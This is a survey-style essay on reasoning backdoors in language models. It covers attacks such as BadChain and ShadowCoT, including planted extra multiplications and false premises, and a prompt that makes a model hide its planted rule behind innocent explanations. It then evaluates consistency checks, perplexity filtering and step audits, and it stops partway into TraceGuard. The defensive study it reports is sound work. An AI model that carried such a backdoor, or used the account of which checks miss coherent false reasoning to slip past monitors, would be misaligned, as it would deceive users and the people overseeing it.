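# Defending Language Models Against Reasoning Backdoors: From Consistency Checks to Inspection of Internal States

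## What a reasoning backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some broader condition. A reasoning backdoor corrupts a language model's reasoning. When the trigger is present, the model reaches a wrong or harmful answer, but the reasoning it writes out can still look sound. Without the trigger, the model behaves as it should, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor.

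*TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that users and automated reviewers tend to assume a conclusion is reliable if the written derivation behind it is sound. A reasoning backdoor exploits that assumption.

### How a language model produces its reasoning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A long answer is therefore a sequence of hundreds or thousands of selected tokens, each with its own probability.

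The model turns the incoming text into those probabilities through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token position, often several thousand numbers long. This list is called the hidden state, or activation. The model's weights determine how each layer turns one set of hidden states into the next. The weights are numbers fixed by training, whereas the hidden states change with every prompt.

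Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one position to another. When a model writes "she", a head may be using the hidden state at a name forty tokens earlier. In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention is the only route between positions, so a trigger at the top of a prompt can affect a calculation further down only through attention.

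A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model can also attend directly to the question when it produces the answer, so the written steps may have little to do with how it reached that answer.

### From planted labels to planted reasoning

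Backdoors began in computer vision, where an attacker taught an image classifier to give a chosen label whenever a small pattern appeared in the picture. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit reasoning, traces their move to language. Some early triggers were odd characters or fixed sentences, while others, such as a writing style or a particular sentence structure, were harder to spot. A trigger can also depend on meaning. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical legal assistant that goes wrong only when a contract pairs a certain company with a certain jurisdiction. A filter that looks for strange strings might catch odd characters, but it can't catch a trigger like this one.

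*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gross domestic product forecast whose correct value was 20.8284. When the question contained the trigger, the model added a reasoning step that multiplied the result by 2.1, and it reported about 43.74. Someone skimming the calculation would see steps that lead to the stated number.

Guo and colleagues put this in symbols. Let *x* be the question, *Z* the written steps *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, and *y* the answer. A traditional backdoor maps *x* plus a trigger directly to a chosen *y*; a reasoning backdoor interferes along the path *x* → *Z* → *y*. A step has support if it follows from the question and the steps before it. Guo and colleagues define a chain as backdoored when it contains a step *z*ₖ without support that the trigger τ makes almost certain:

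P(*z*ₖ | *x*, earlier steps, τ) ≈ 1

The multiplication by 2.1 fits the formula well, since nothing in the question justifies it and the trigger reliably causes it. But the formula misses cases where a model writes a faultless chain and then gives an answer that does not follow from it, because every step in *Z* is still supported. Guo and colleagues rightly include such cases among the attacks they want to catch. A usable definition must also cover whether the answer follows from the steps.

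### Prompt backdoors and trained backdoors

A prompt backdoor sits in the text that the model receives, either in its instructions or in the worked examples that accompany a question, and leaves the weights unchanged. Xiang and colleagues tested such a backdoor on six benchmarks of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic reasoning. On average, it had its intended effect in 76.6% of cases with Llama 2, 85.1% with GPT-3.5, 87.1% with PaLM 2 and 97.0% with GPT-4. All four models are long out of date, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Xiang and colleagues also concluded that stronger reasoners are more susceptible. This is plausible, because a model that is good at picking up patterns from examples will pick up bad ones too, but four models are limited evidence for a trend.

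Tampered training or direct editing puts a trained backdoor in the model's weights. *Critical-CoT* (2026) proposes a defence against both trained backdoors and those carried in the prompt, and gives an example of each. In the prompt example, a rare phrase causes the model to multiply the correct answer by 2.9. In the trained example, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) has stored the backdoor in the model, and a short string of punctuation causes it to multiply the answer by 2.1 even though the prompt contains no bad examples.

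A prompt backdoor and a trained backdoor are hard to tell apart from the output alone, since both show an extra multiplication. They differ in where the evidence is and who can remove the backdoor. A person who can read the entire prompt can in principle find a prompt backdoor, and deleting the offending text removes it. With a trained backdoor, the prompt may contain nothing suspicious except the trigger, and the fault is in every copy of the weights.

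Fewer people read the entire prompt than one might expect. A company may buy its prompts from an outside prompt-writing service, one of the attack routes Xiang and colleagues consider, and someone chatting with a customised assistant normally never sees the instructions its maker wrote. The weights may also be untrustworthy. Guo and colleagues note that organisations take models from public repositories or fine-tune them on data whose origin nobody has checked.

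### What the backdoor corrupts

The most visible kind of reasoning backdoor corrupts the written steps. Guo and colleagues imagine a coding assistant with a planted rule that exempts certain variables from sanitisation, the cleaning of untrusted input before a program uses it. When the trigger appears, the assistant applies the exemption and writes a fluent justification for leaving out the security check. In principle, the defender can point to the step that invokes the rule and ask where the rule came from.

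A backdoor can instead break the link between the reasoning steps and the answer, so that the stated steps don't produce the answer. In another of their scenarios, a compliance system rejects an applicant because of a protected attribute, then invents a missing qualification to explain the rejection. A reader can catch the invention by checking the applicant's file, but probably not from the explanation alone. This dependence on outside evidence will limit many text-based checks.

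The last target is the model's internal computation. Hu and colleagues describe ShadowCoT, an attack that alters a model's internal attention pathways so that its reasoning seems coherent but is fundamentally flawed. The written reasoning is an effect of this tampering, so the hidden states and attention heads provide more direct evidence of it. Guo and colleagues describe a related category, "latent" attacks, in which a hidden condition switches the model to a different way of reasoning, but their example still leaves evidence in the text, namely invented legal precedents. Models that use latent reasoning work through several steps without writing them down, so an attack on them may leave no such evidence.

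A single backdoor can do more than one of these things. For example, an altered attention pathway may well produce a false written step. A defender who finds that step has detected the attack, even without finding the altered pathway that caused it.

### Associative, passive and active attacks

Hu and colleagues sort the attacks differently, by the part that the model's own reasoning plays in them.

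In an associative attack, the trigger leads directly to the attacker's chosen behaviour, bypassing the model's reasoning. The clearest example in the survey is Breaking of Thought, a backdoor that makes a reasoning model skip its thinking and answer immediately, which often makes its answers less reliable.

In a passive attack, the model reasons but is "passive" in that it merely follows a planted rule. For example, a customised chatbot might carry a hidden instruction to put every message containing the trigger into a category the attacker chose, whatever the message is about.

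In an active attack, the model learns a flawed pattern from examples and applies it to new questions by itself. *BadChain*, which adds an extra multiplication, is an active attack.

The division provides useful terms but doesn't sort attacks cleanly. It doesn't separate prompt backdoors from trained ones. Breaking of Thought, for instance, has one version that changes the weights and one that does not. The line between passive and active is also unclear, since Hu and colleagues class DarkMind as passive although they describe it as working through examples in the prompt. Some of the attacks they class as active, such as one that recovers knowledge a model was supposed to have forgotten, involve no hidden trigger and are not backdoors in the sense used here.

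The associative class offers defenders the most practical warning. Hu and colleagues observe that a defence that searches the reasoning for contradictions cannot work when the model writes no reasoning. A defender who is able to notice that the reasoning has suddenly disappeared can treat its absence as a clue.

### Choosing a check by what is open to inspection

A defender's choice of method therefore depends first on what they can examine. Security researchers usually distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to give a system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, which lets the defender fine-tune the model and inspect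 its weights, activations and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in any one number in the model would change the output.

The meanings of these terms vary between papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a company that runs a third party's model, with no view of the internals. In their comparison of methods, Hu and colleagues label a defence called UniGuardian black-box, but they also list the model's logits, the raw scores from which token probabilities are computed, among its requirements, so many customers of a hosted model could not run it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats access to token probabilities as a separate category. This is sensible for reasoning backdoors, and it gives four levels of access.

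| Level of access | What it allows a defender to do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Look for contradictions; audit each written step, where the chain of thought is available | API customer, often without the raw chain |
| Token probabilities | Measure how far a phrase in the prompt shifts the model's choices | Host of an open-weight model; developer; API customer for some models only |
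| Hidden states | Fit probes (simple classifiers that read hidden states); watch layers and attention heads during a run | Host of an open-weight model; developer |
| Weights | Search for unknown triggers with the help of gradients; edit or retrain the model | Host of an open-weight model; developer |

An API customer here is someone who sends requests to a model that runs on another company's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The levels of access are cumulative, because whoever holds the weights can run the model and record everything it computes. The host of an open-weight model can therefore inspect almost as much as the developer can. The host usually lacks the training data and the history of the model's development, which Casper and colleagues treat as a separate, "outside-the-box" form of access. Only the developer, or whoever did the fine-tuning,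 can go back and find a poisoned training example.

The table omits what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, under which an outside auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its parameters. This would let people who neither host nor develop the model inspect its hidden states and gradients.

The "text only" access at the bottom of the table often provides less text than a newcomer would expect. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers of Anthropic's API receive at most a summary of the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. Several of these models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI likewise hides the reasoning tokens of the models it hosts, but a company that runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models itself can get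 the full chain. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) explains how to do this and advises against showing the chain to end users.

So a customer who checks a summary for contradictions is checking the summariser's prose. The summary might keep or omit a multiplication that the problem doesn't justify, and the customer can't tell which. OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens each response used, which leaves one small signal. A backdoor that makes the model skip its reasoning, or pad it enormously, could show up in that count even when the reasoning text is hidden. The signal would be noisy, because current models already adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

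Token probabilities have also become harder to get. J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them although Gemini 2.5 Flash had, and a reply confirmed that the 3.x models no longer do. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, has listed token probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models in its documentation. However, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, obtained them from several GPT-5 models, some with reasoning switched off, but got server errors when they asked for more than one candidate token. A defence that needs token probabilities may therefore work on one hosted model and be impossible to run on its successor.

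The lower levels of access are still useful, but they limit what a defender can establish. Casper and colleagues judge black-box testing unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are too many possible inputs to try and the tester has to guess which ones matter. A customer may notice a backdoor when it fires, but testing by queries alone cannot establish beforehand that a model has none.

### Four numbers for judging a defence

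Most claims about defences rely on four measures, and a small invented test is enough to define them. A tester asks a backdoored model ten questions, five with the trigger and five without. A detector gives each response a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The triggered responses score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The clean ones score 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

**Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect. If the backdoor works on four of the five triggered questions and fails on the one that scored 0.3, the attack success rate is 80%. When a defence repairs the model or its prompt, the tester can measure how well it works by comparing the attack success rate before and after the repair.

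**Detection rate** is the share of triggered cases that the defence flags. If the detector flags everything above 0.5, it catches four of the five triggered cases, or 80%. The backdoor failed in the missed case, so the detector catches every successful attack. A published rate can therefore differ considerably depending on whether it counts all triggered inputs or only successful attacks.

The **false-positive rate** is the share of clean cases that the defence flags by mistake. Here it is one in five, or 20%, because of the clean response that scored 0.65. Raising the threshold to 0.68 would remove this mistake but also lower the detection rate to 60%.

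**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Five triggered and five clean cases make 25 pairs, and the triggered case has the higher score in 22 of them, for an AUROC of 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

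Triggered inputs are likely to be rare in deployment, so even a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 can raise mostly false alarms. If one request in a thousand carried a trigger, then over 10,000 requests the detector with the 0.5 threshold would flag 8 of the 10 triggered ones and about 2,000 clean ones. Roughly one alarm in 250 would be real.

Attack success rate can also miss attacks, depending on how a study defines the "intended effect". Many studies count a success only when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Hu and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model produce very long, expensive reasoning but still answer correctly. Judged by its answers, that attack has a success rate near zero, and the model's accuracy on clean questions stays high, so the attack would look harmless on both of the usual measures. Breaking of Thought instead counts how often the trigger makes the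 model skip its reasoning.

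## Checking the text for contradictions, and why a coherent false chain passes

A defender who can see only a model's text can still check it for contradictions. Researchers have tried three text-only checks on reasoning backdoors. With Chain-of-Scrutiny, the defender gets the model to write out its reasoning and compares that reasoning with the original response. With prompt variation, the defender rewords or reorders the prompt and looks for answers that change. With perplexity filtering, the defender uses a second language model to score how natural the text is and discards text that scores badly. This scoring uses token probabilities, but they come from a model the defender runs, so an API customer can use all three checks.

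An invented example can test these checks. A customer orders twelve boxes at 5 dollars each with 10% off. The boxes cost 60 dollars, the discount removes 6, and the correct total is 54. If the question contains a trigger, the model might instead write that twelve boxes at 5 dollars cost 60, 10% off leaves 54, a 10% handling fee adds 5.40, and the total is 59.40. The arithmetic is correct and the answer follows from the steps, but the question never mentioned a handling fee.

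### Chain-of-Scrutiny: comparing the reasoning with the response

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) designed the check in *Chain-of-Scrutiny* for people who use a model through an API and may have bought their prompts from an untrustworthy service. Hu and colleagues call it the first defence to use a model's own reasoning against backdoors at the time of use. It rests on the theory that a backdoored model has learned a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer, bypassing reasoning. If the defender makes the model reason anyway, the reasoning should lead to a different answer from the shortcut.

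The check has two stages. In the first, the defender adds a worked example to the prompt. The example restates what the question asks, assesses each answer option and draws a conclusion from those assessments. The model then follows the same layout on the new question. Because its reasoning appears in the visible answer, the check works even when the provider hides the raw chain of thought. However, this reasoning is a second account and may differ from whatever produced the first answer.

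The second stage is the scrutiny. The defender raises an alarm if any of three things is true:

- the new answer differs from the original one;
- the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule;
- the reasoning steps contradict the original response.

A person can apply these rules by hand. In the experiments, GPT-4 applied them.

One example from Li and colleagues shows the kind of contradiction they mean. A multiple-choice question asks what someone can estimate from an object's actual brightness and its apparent brightness. In its reasoning steps, the model dismisses speed and composition, describes size as only one factor, and notes that comparing the two brightnesses can help to estimate distance. It then picks size, the option the attacker wanted, and a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing any astronomy.

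On four multiple-choice benchmarks, simply asking GPT-4 to explain its answers exposed only 6 to 15% of triggered inputs, because the malicious prompt also told the model to give an innocent explanation to hide its rule. Chain-of-Scrutiny detected 86 to 95% on the same benchmarks with GPT-4, and roughly 72 to 87% with GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 3. Much of the gain probably comes from making the model assess each option in writing, since a false explanation then has to be consistent with every assessment.

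The false alarms are a bigger problem. On three of the benchmarks, the check flagged 3 to 28% of clean inputs, depending on the model. On the fourth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, it flagged 57 to 77%. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning often changes an answer, usually for the better, and the first rule treats any change as a sign of attack. The models were also poor at mathematics and sometimes produced steps with little connection to the problem. Both causes should matter less with current models, which reason even before their first answer and make fewer algebra mistakes, but only measurement can show whether the false-positive rate has fallen to a usable level.

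To cut the false alarms, Li and colleagues suggest dropping the first rule and comparing the reasoning only with its own final answer. They accept that this would detect fewer triggered inputs, but argue that the missed ones are harmless because the model has reasoned to a correct answer. That argument works for an attack that skips the reasoning, but not for the handling fee, where the reasoning itself arrives at the wrong total. Under the narrower rule, the corrupted chain passes every time, since 59.40 follows from its steps. Under the original three rules, the outcome depends on the second run. If the fee disappears, the second run gives 54 instead of 59.40, and the check detects the attack. If the fee comes back, both runs give 59.40 and the check finds no contradiction, unless the judge classifies the fee as a "special rule".

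Li and colleagues anticipated this problem and tested their check on *BadChain*, the prompt backdoor that inserts an extra reasoning step. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems, the check detected 77% of triggered inputs with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, it detected 52% and 38%, respectively. The false-positive rate was 1% or less throughout. The check still has some value against corrupted reasoning, but it misses far more triggered inputs than it did with the shortcut attacks.

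The detection rate also varied with the kind of trigger, in no obvious pattern. With GPT-4o, when the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate was 89% on the arithmetic problems and 43% on the letter task. When the trigger was a writing style, the rates were 41% and 65%.

*Critical-CoT* reports less favourable results. With Chain-of-Scrutiny on gpt-oss-20b, the planted step still appeared in 60 to 64% of responses to triggered questions, compared with 87 to 90% without a defence, and accuracy on clean questions fell by 4 to 6 points. According to the paper, the planted step usually agrees with the poisoned answer, so a search for contradictions between them finds none. *Critical-CoT* promotes a competing defence. Its figures also measure how much of the attack remains after Chain-of-Scrutiny is applied, so they aren't directly comparable with a detection rate.

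Li and colleagues tested only prompt backdoors. They expect the method to carry over to trained backdoors in theory, but left that for later work. With a prompt backdoor, the model's weights are intact, and the defender's clean example competes with the attacker's bad ones. A trained backdoor is in the weights themselves, and the second run uses those same weights with the trigger still in the question, so the fee is more likely to come back.

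### Prompt variation: looking for unstable answers

The second check assumes that a backdoor is brittle. In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) perturb or reorder the original prompt, run the model on each variant, and treat outputs that vary a lot as suspicious.

Older perturbation tests used the opposite rule. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a defender using STRIP makes several perturbed copies of an input and flags the input if the predictions vary too little. With RAP, as described in *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the defender adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence on clean inputs, and treats an input as suspect if the confidence hardly changes. Both methods target backdoored classifiers, in which a trigger can fix the label regardless of the other words in the sentence.

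Which of the two seemingly contradictory rules applies depends on whether the trigger survives the change to the prompt. If the defender alters the rest of the prompt and leaves the trigger intact, a strong backdoor keeps working and the output is unusually stable. If the change breaks the trigger, the backdoor switches off and the answer changes sharply. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which has happened, and so cannot be sure whether stability is reassuring or alarming.

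In the box example, suppose the defender rewrites "twelve boxes at 5 dollars" as "a dozen boxes, 5 dollars each". If the trigger is a phrase elsewhere in the question and every variant keeps it, the model adds the handling fee each time and reaches a total of 59.40. The answers agree, so the check passes them. If one rewording removes the phrase, the model answers 54 for that variant, and the defender has good evidence of a problem. A trigger that depends on meaning would survive any rewording that preserves the question's meaning.

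Xiang and colleagues measured how the success of a prompt backdoor depends on where its trigger appears. In their *BadChain* examples, the trigger came at the end of the question, and the attack succeeded against GPT-4 in 97% of cases on GSM8K. The rate fell to 6% when they moved the trigger to the middle of the question and to 10% when they moved it to the beginning, so reordering the question would have exposed most of these attacks. But on two common-sense benchmarks, the attack succeeded in 99 or 100% of cases wherever the trigger appeared, so reordering would have exposed almost none. A defender who had tested prompt variation only on arithmetic would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

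Consistency checks can also flag clean prompts. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022), which is about training, not backdoors, starts from the observation that a language model's predictions typically differ between prompts for the same task. Newer models are presumably less sensitive to wording, but any remaining sensitivity causes false alarms.

A simpler version of the same idea is to run the model several times on the same prompt and take the majority answer. This helps with ordinary mistakes because random errors tend to differ from run to run, while correct answers coincide. But a backdoor produces the same error each time, and if every run adds a handling fee, the majority answer is still wrong. Xiang and colleagues compared a majority vote over ten runs with a single run across 48 combinations of model, task and trigger. In 41 of them, the attack succeeded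 at least as often with voting as without it.

Xiang and colleagues also tried reordering as a repair. They shuffled the reasoning steps inside the prompt's worked examples, hoping to break the link between the planted step and the answer. On GSM8K with GPT-4, this lowered the attack success rate from 97% to about 38%, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 91% to 84%. Shuffling individual words lowered the attack success rate to 0.4% and accuracy to 54%. Good and bad examples both depend on the order of their steps, so shuffling damages both. It also doesn't help against a trained backdoor, which needs no examples in the prompt.

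### Perplexity filtering: looking for unnatural text

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given language model. The formula for a text of *n* tokens, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, uses the probability of each token given the ones before it:

PPL = [P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)]^(−1/*n*)

A perplexity of 20 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. Replacing the last token with a strange one that has a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 11.2, so a single odd word can make a short text look much less natural.

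Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a defence. ONION works on the input, before it reaches the model under protection. A small language model, GPT-2, computes the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole sentence. The defender then deletes each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity as *p*ᵢ, and gives the word a suspicion score:

*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

A high score means the sentence reads much more naturally without that word. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", the stray "cf" should have the highest score. The defender removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

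ONION worked well against the backdoors of its day. Qi and colleagues tested it on text classifiers with five kinds of attack, and it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points while lowering accuracy by about one point. Their results for one attack on film reviews show why. The attack succeeded every time the trigger word stayed in, but only 18% of the time once ONION had removed it. The filter also deleted about 0.6 words per clean review, most of them rare. This did little harm to a sentiment classifier, but it could do a lot of harm in an arithmetic question, where deleting a number or a unit changes the problem.

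Signs of the method's limits appeared early. When the trigger was a complete, natural sentence, ONION lowered the attack success rate on film reviews from almost 100% by only 22 to 34 percentage points. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence rarely makes it more fluent, so no single word stands out.

Perplexity filtering for reasoning backdoors applies the same measure to the model's output. Zhao and colleagues describe using a clean language model to score the generated chain of thought and removing chains with unusually high perplexity. The handling fee easily passes this filter because "A 10% handling fee adds 5.40" is an ordinary sentence, which a language model may well find more predictable than some correct steps in an advanced proof. The filter measures only how predictable the text is, so it can't determine whether this customer owes a fee.

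ONION performs correspondingly poorly against reasoning backdoors. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a detector based on token probabilities, used ONION on model outputs as a baseline. Against *BadChain* with a trigger made of special characters, on Llama 3 8B, ONION's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.69 across five benchmarks. It was also slow because it recalculates perplexity for each deleted token. It took about nine seconds per arithmetic problem, compared with about one second for Chain-of-Scrutiny. ONION can still be very effective when the trigger is a conspicuous token in a simple sentence. Li and colleagues found that it detected every triggered input in their letter-joining task because it removed the stray "cf" each time.

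Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the corrupted chains themselves. The average was 41.9 for *BadChain* chains and 24.7 for ShadowCoT chains. They give no figure for clean chains from the same model, which a defender would need for comparison. If clean chains also average about 25, perplexity would not help a filter distinguish ShadowCoT chains from clean ones.

### Coherence and correctness

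In philosophy, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. The corrupted calculation is valid, because anyone who accepts the handling fee must accept 59.40, but it is unsound because the fee does not exist.

All three surface checks test whether pieces of text agree. Chain-of-Scrutiny compares the reasoning steps with the answer, prompt variation compares one answer with another, and perplexity filtering compares the wording with that of other documents. A false premise can agree with everything that follows it, recur in every variant and be written in normal English, so it can pass all three checks even if the attacker makes no special effort to hide it.

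The false premise need not contradict the question either. The question about the boxes doesn't mention fees, so a handling fee is consistent with it. To object to the fee, a defender has to ask what supports it, as step audits do, or use outside knowledge, such as the shop's price list or an independent calculation.

Surface checks therefore work much better against some backdoors than others. When a backdoor breaks the link between the reasoning and the answer, the text contains a contradiction, and Chain-of-Scrutiny finds it most of the time. A backdoor can instead corrupt a premise from which the model then reasons faithfully. In that case better reasoning makes the problem worse, because a more capable model will leave fewer inconsistencies to detect. The same limit probably applies to ReAgent, a defence for AI agents described by Hu and colleagues, in which the defender checks that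 an agent's actions match its stated thoughts. An agent that has accepted a false premise can act entirely in line with it.

A long legal or medical argument may expose a false premise, because an invented rule has many chances to contradict real ones. This is less likely in a five-line calculation. The checker must also be able to recognise the contradiction, which requires knowledge of the subject as well as a check for consistency.

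### What the checks found against ShadowCoT

Zhao and colleagues tested all three checks on ShadowCoT, their trained backdoor that alters the model's internal computation. For comparison, they also tested the checks on BadChain and on DarkMind, a backdoor for customised chatbots. For each attack, they drew 800 triggered inputs at random and measured the share that each check flagged.

| Attack | Chain-of-Scrutiny | Prompt variation | Perplexity filtering |
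|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | 48.3% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| DarkMind | 32.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| ShadowCoT | 11.3% | 13.7% | 10.2% |

With 800 inputs, sampling error on the ShadowCoT figures is only about two percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between ShadowCoT and BadChain. Even if no two of the three checks ever flagged the same input, running them all together would catch only 35.2% of the triggered inputs.

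However, the table omits false-positive rates, and the main text doesn't give them for any of the checks. A detector that flagged 11.3% of all inputs at random would also catch 11.3% of the triggered ones, so the ShadowCoT figures could reflect a weak signal or none at all. The *BadChain* figures are just as hard to interpret, since a 48.3% detection rate would be respectable with a false-positive rate of 1% but nearly useless with one of 45%. Zhao and colleagues could have measured false-positive rates, because their evaluation set contained 1,600 clean samples alongside the 1,600 triggered ones.

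They also did not test a detector that reads hidden states. Their conclusion that defences must go beyond surface consistency is fair, but the experiment covers only text checks. An attack that leaves little trace in the text may leave a clear one in the computation it has altered, and these results don't show whether it does.

The printed examples also raise doubts about how well the checks worked. In one ShadowCoT chain, a girl has 24 pencils and gives away 5, but the model subtracts 6 and reports 18. Another chain places Napoleon's birth in 1779 and concludes that he was born before the American Revolution, on the grounds that 1779 is before 1776. Each chain contains a slip that an attentive reader can catch from the text alone, so neither is a coherent argument from a false premise. If these examples are typical, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, some detections were missed because the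 checking was weak, not because of the inherent limit of consistency checks.

The description of the method suggests a possible cause. Zhao and colleagues write that their version of Chain-of-Scrutiny has the model re-verify its own chain and flags contradictions between the steps and the final answer. The contradiction in the pencil chain is between two steps, while the last step and the answer both give 18. The description also omits the comparison with an original response, the first of the three rules in the published method. If the implementation matches the description, the test covered a narrower check than the one Li and colleagues proposed.

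### Why a second test found much higher detection

Park and colleagues also ran Chain-of-Scrutiny against *BadChain*, and it worked almost perfectly on arithmetic. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was about 0.98 on both GSM8K and a second set of word problems. It detected 97% of the attacks on GSM8K at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. Zhao and colleagues report 48.3% for what is nominally the same check against the same attack.

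On StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the check had an AUROC of 0.82 with the same model, but it detected only 17% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

The two papers measure detection differently. The original check gives a yes-or-no verdict, but Park and colleagues changed it to produce a confidence score between 0 and 1 so they could compute an AUROC and choose a threshold. They also appear to have scored only successful attacks, because they describe detection as unmeasurable in a case where the attack success rate fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues instead sampled from all triggered inputs. This difference explains only part of the gap. *BadChain* succeeded about 80% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, so a check that caught every successful attack and nothing else would have scored about 80%, not 48%.

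The mix of tasks may explain more. The *ShadowCoT* evaluation set combines two kinds of mathematics with formal logic and StrategyQA, and the table gives a single detection rate for all of them. If detection was high on arithmetic and very low on StrategyQA, as Park and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B, an overall rate near 50% would be unsurprising. A breakdown by task would show whether this happened.

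The strength of the checker probably matters too. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. In the *ShadowCoT* test, the model re-verified its own chain, and no model in that study had more than about 7 billion parameters. Park and colleagues also seem to have had each model check itself, since the compute they report for the check grows with the size of the model under test. Their detection rate on StrategyQA rises sharply with model size, from 17% with Llama 3 8B and 11% with Qwen3 8B to 81% with Qwen3 32B and 98% with Llama 3.3 70B.

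This pattern helps explain the failure on StrategyQA. *BadChain* reverses the answers there, so the model argues for "yes" and then answers "no", which should be easy to spot. Detection more likely fails because a small model gives high suspicion scores to many honest arguments, so the defender has to set the threshold too high to catch most attacks. Raising the permitted false-positive rate to 10% increases detection only to 32%. On arithmetic, the small model can distinguish an unexplained multiplication from honest work without much difficulty.

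The exact value of 98% for the 70B model on StrategyQA may not be reliable, because the table has contradictory figures for the same model on the letter-joining task. There, Chain-of-Scrutiny has an AUROC of 0.54 and a detection rate of 100% at 5% false positives, but that detection rate would require an AUROC of at least 0.95. The other models alone still support the trend with size on StrategyQA.

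The F1 score that Park and colleagues report, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, could also mislead a defender. With Llama 3 8B at the default threshold, F1 is higher on StrategyQA (0.86) than on GSM8K (0.77), but at a 5% false-positive rate, detection is higher on GSM8K. Their test contained many attacks, so false alarms had a modest effect on F1. Triggers are rare in deployment, so the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is much closer to what an operator would experience.

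Each group also had a stake in its result. Zhao and colleagues were testing defences against their own attack, and a low detection rate made the attack look stronger. Park and colleagues were promoting a rival to Chain-of-Scrutiny, so the high figures they reported for Chain-of-Scrutiny on arithmetic went against their interest and deserve more weight.

Even so, those figures don't replace a test on ShadowCoT. *BadChain* is a prompt backdoor, and its extra multiplication is cruder than a plausible fee. A more informative experiment would use a strong outside model to apply the original three rules to both ShadowCoT's chains and the 1,600 clean samples. If detection stayed near 11% at a low false-positive rate, that would be good evidence that coherent false reasoning defeats consistency checks in practice. If detection rose substantially, a weak checker would better explain the published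 result.

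## Auditing the reasoning one step at a time

A step audit checks whether each written step follows from the question and the steps before it. The invented handling fee can pass every consistency check, but it fails a step audit on the line where it first appears because nothing in the question or the earlier steps supports it.

### How TraceGuard audits a chain

Guo and colleagues built TraceGuard as a firewall between a language model and whatever uses its answers. A second, usually smaller model, the verifier, receives the question, chain of thought and answer, and audits them before the answer is used. The defender treats the main model as untrusted, including what it writes about its own reasoning, and trusts only the verifier, which runs on the defender's hardware. TraceGuard doesn't need access to the main model's weights, but it needs the full chain of thought, which many API customers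 never receive.

The verifier labels every step "supported" or "unsupported". The first unsupported step is the point of fracture. Any later step that relies on it is also unsupported, so the verifier has to check each step and everything it depends on.

In one worked example, Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva, and the task is to find how many Minerva has. The chain starts correctly with 813 = M + 125, but the next step is M = 813 + 125, and the last step gives 938. The fracture is the step that adds 125 instead of subtracting it. The last step adds correctly but is still unsupported, because it uses the false equation.

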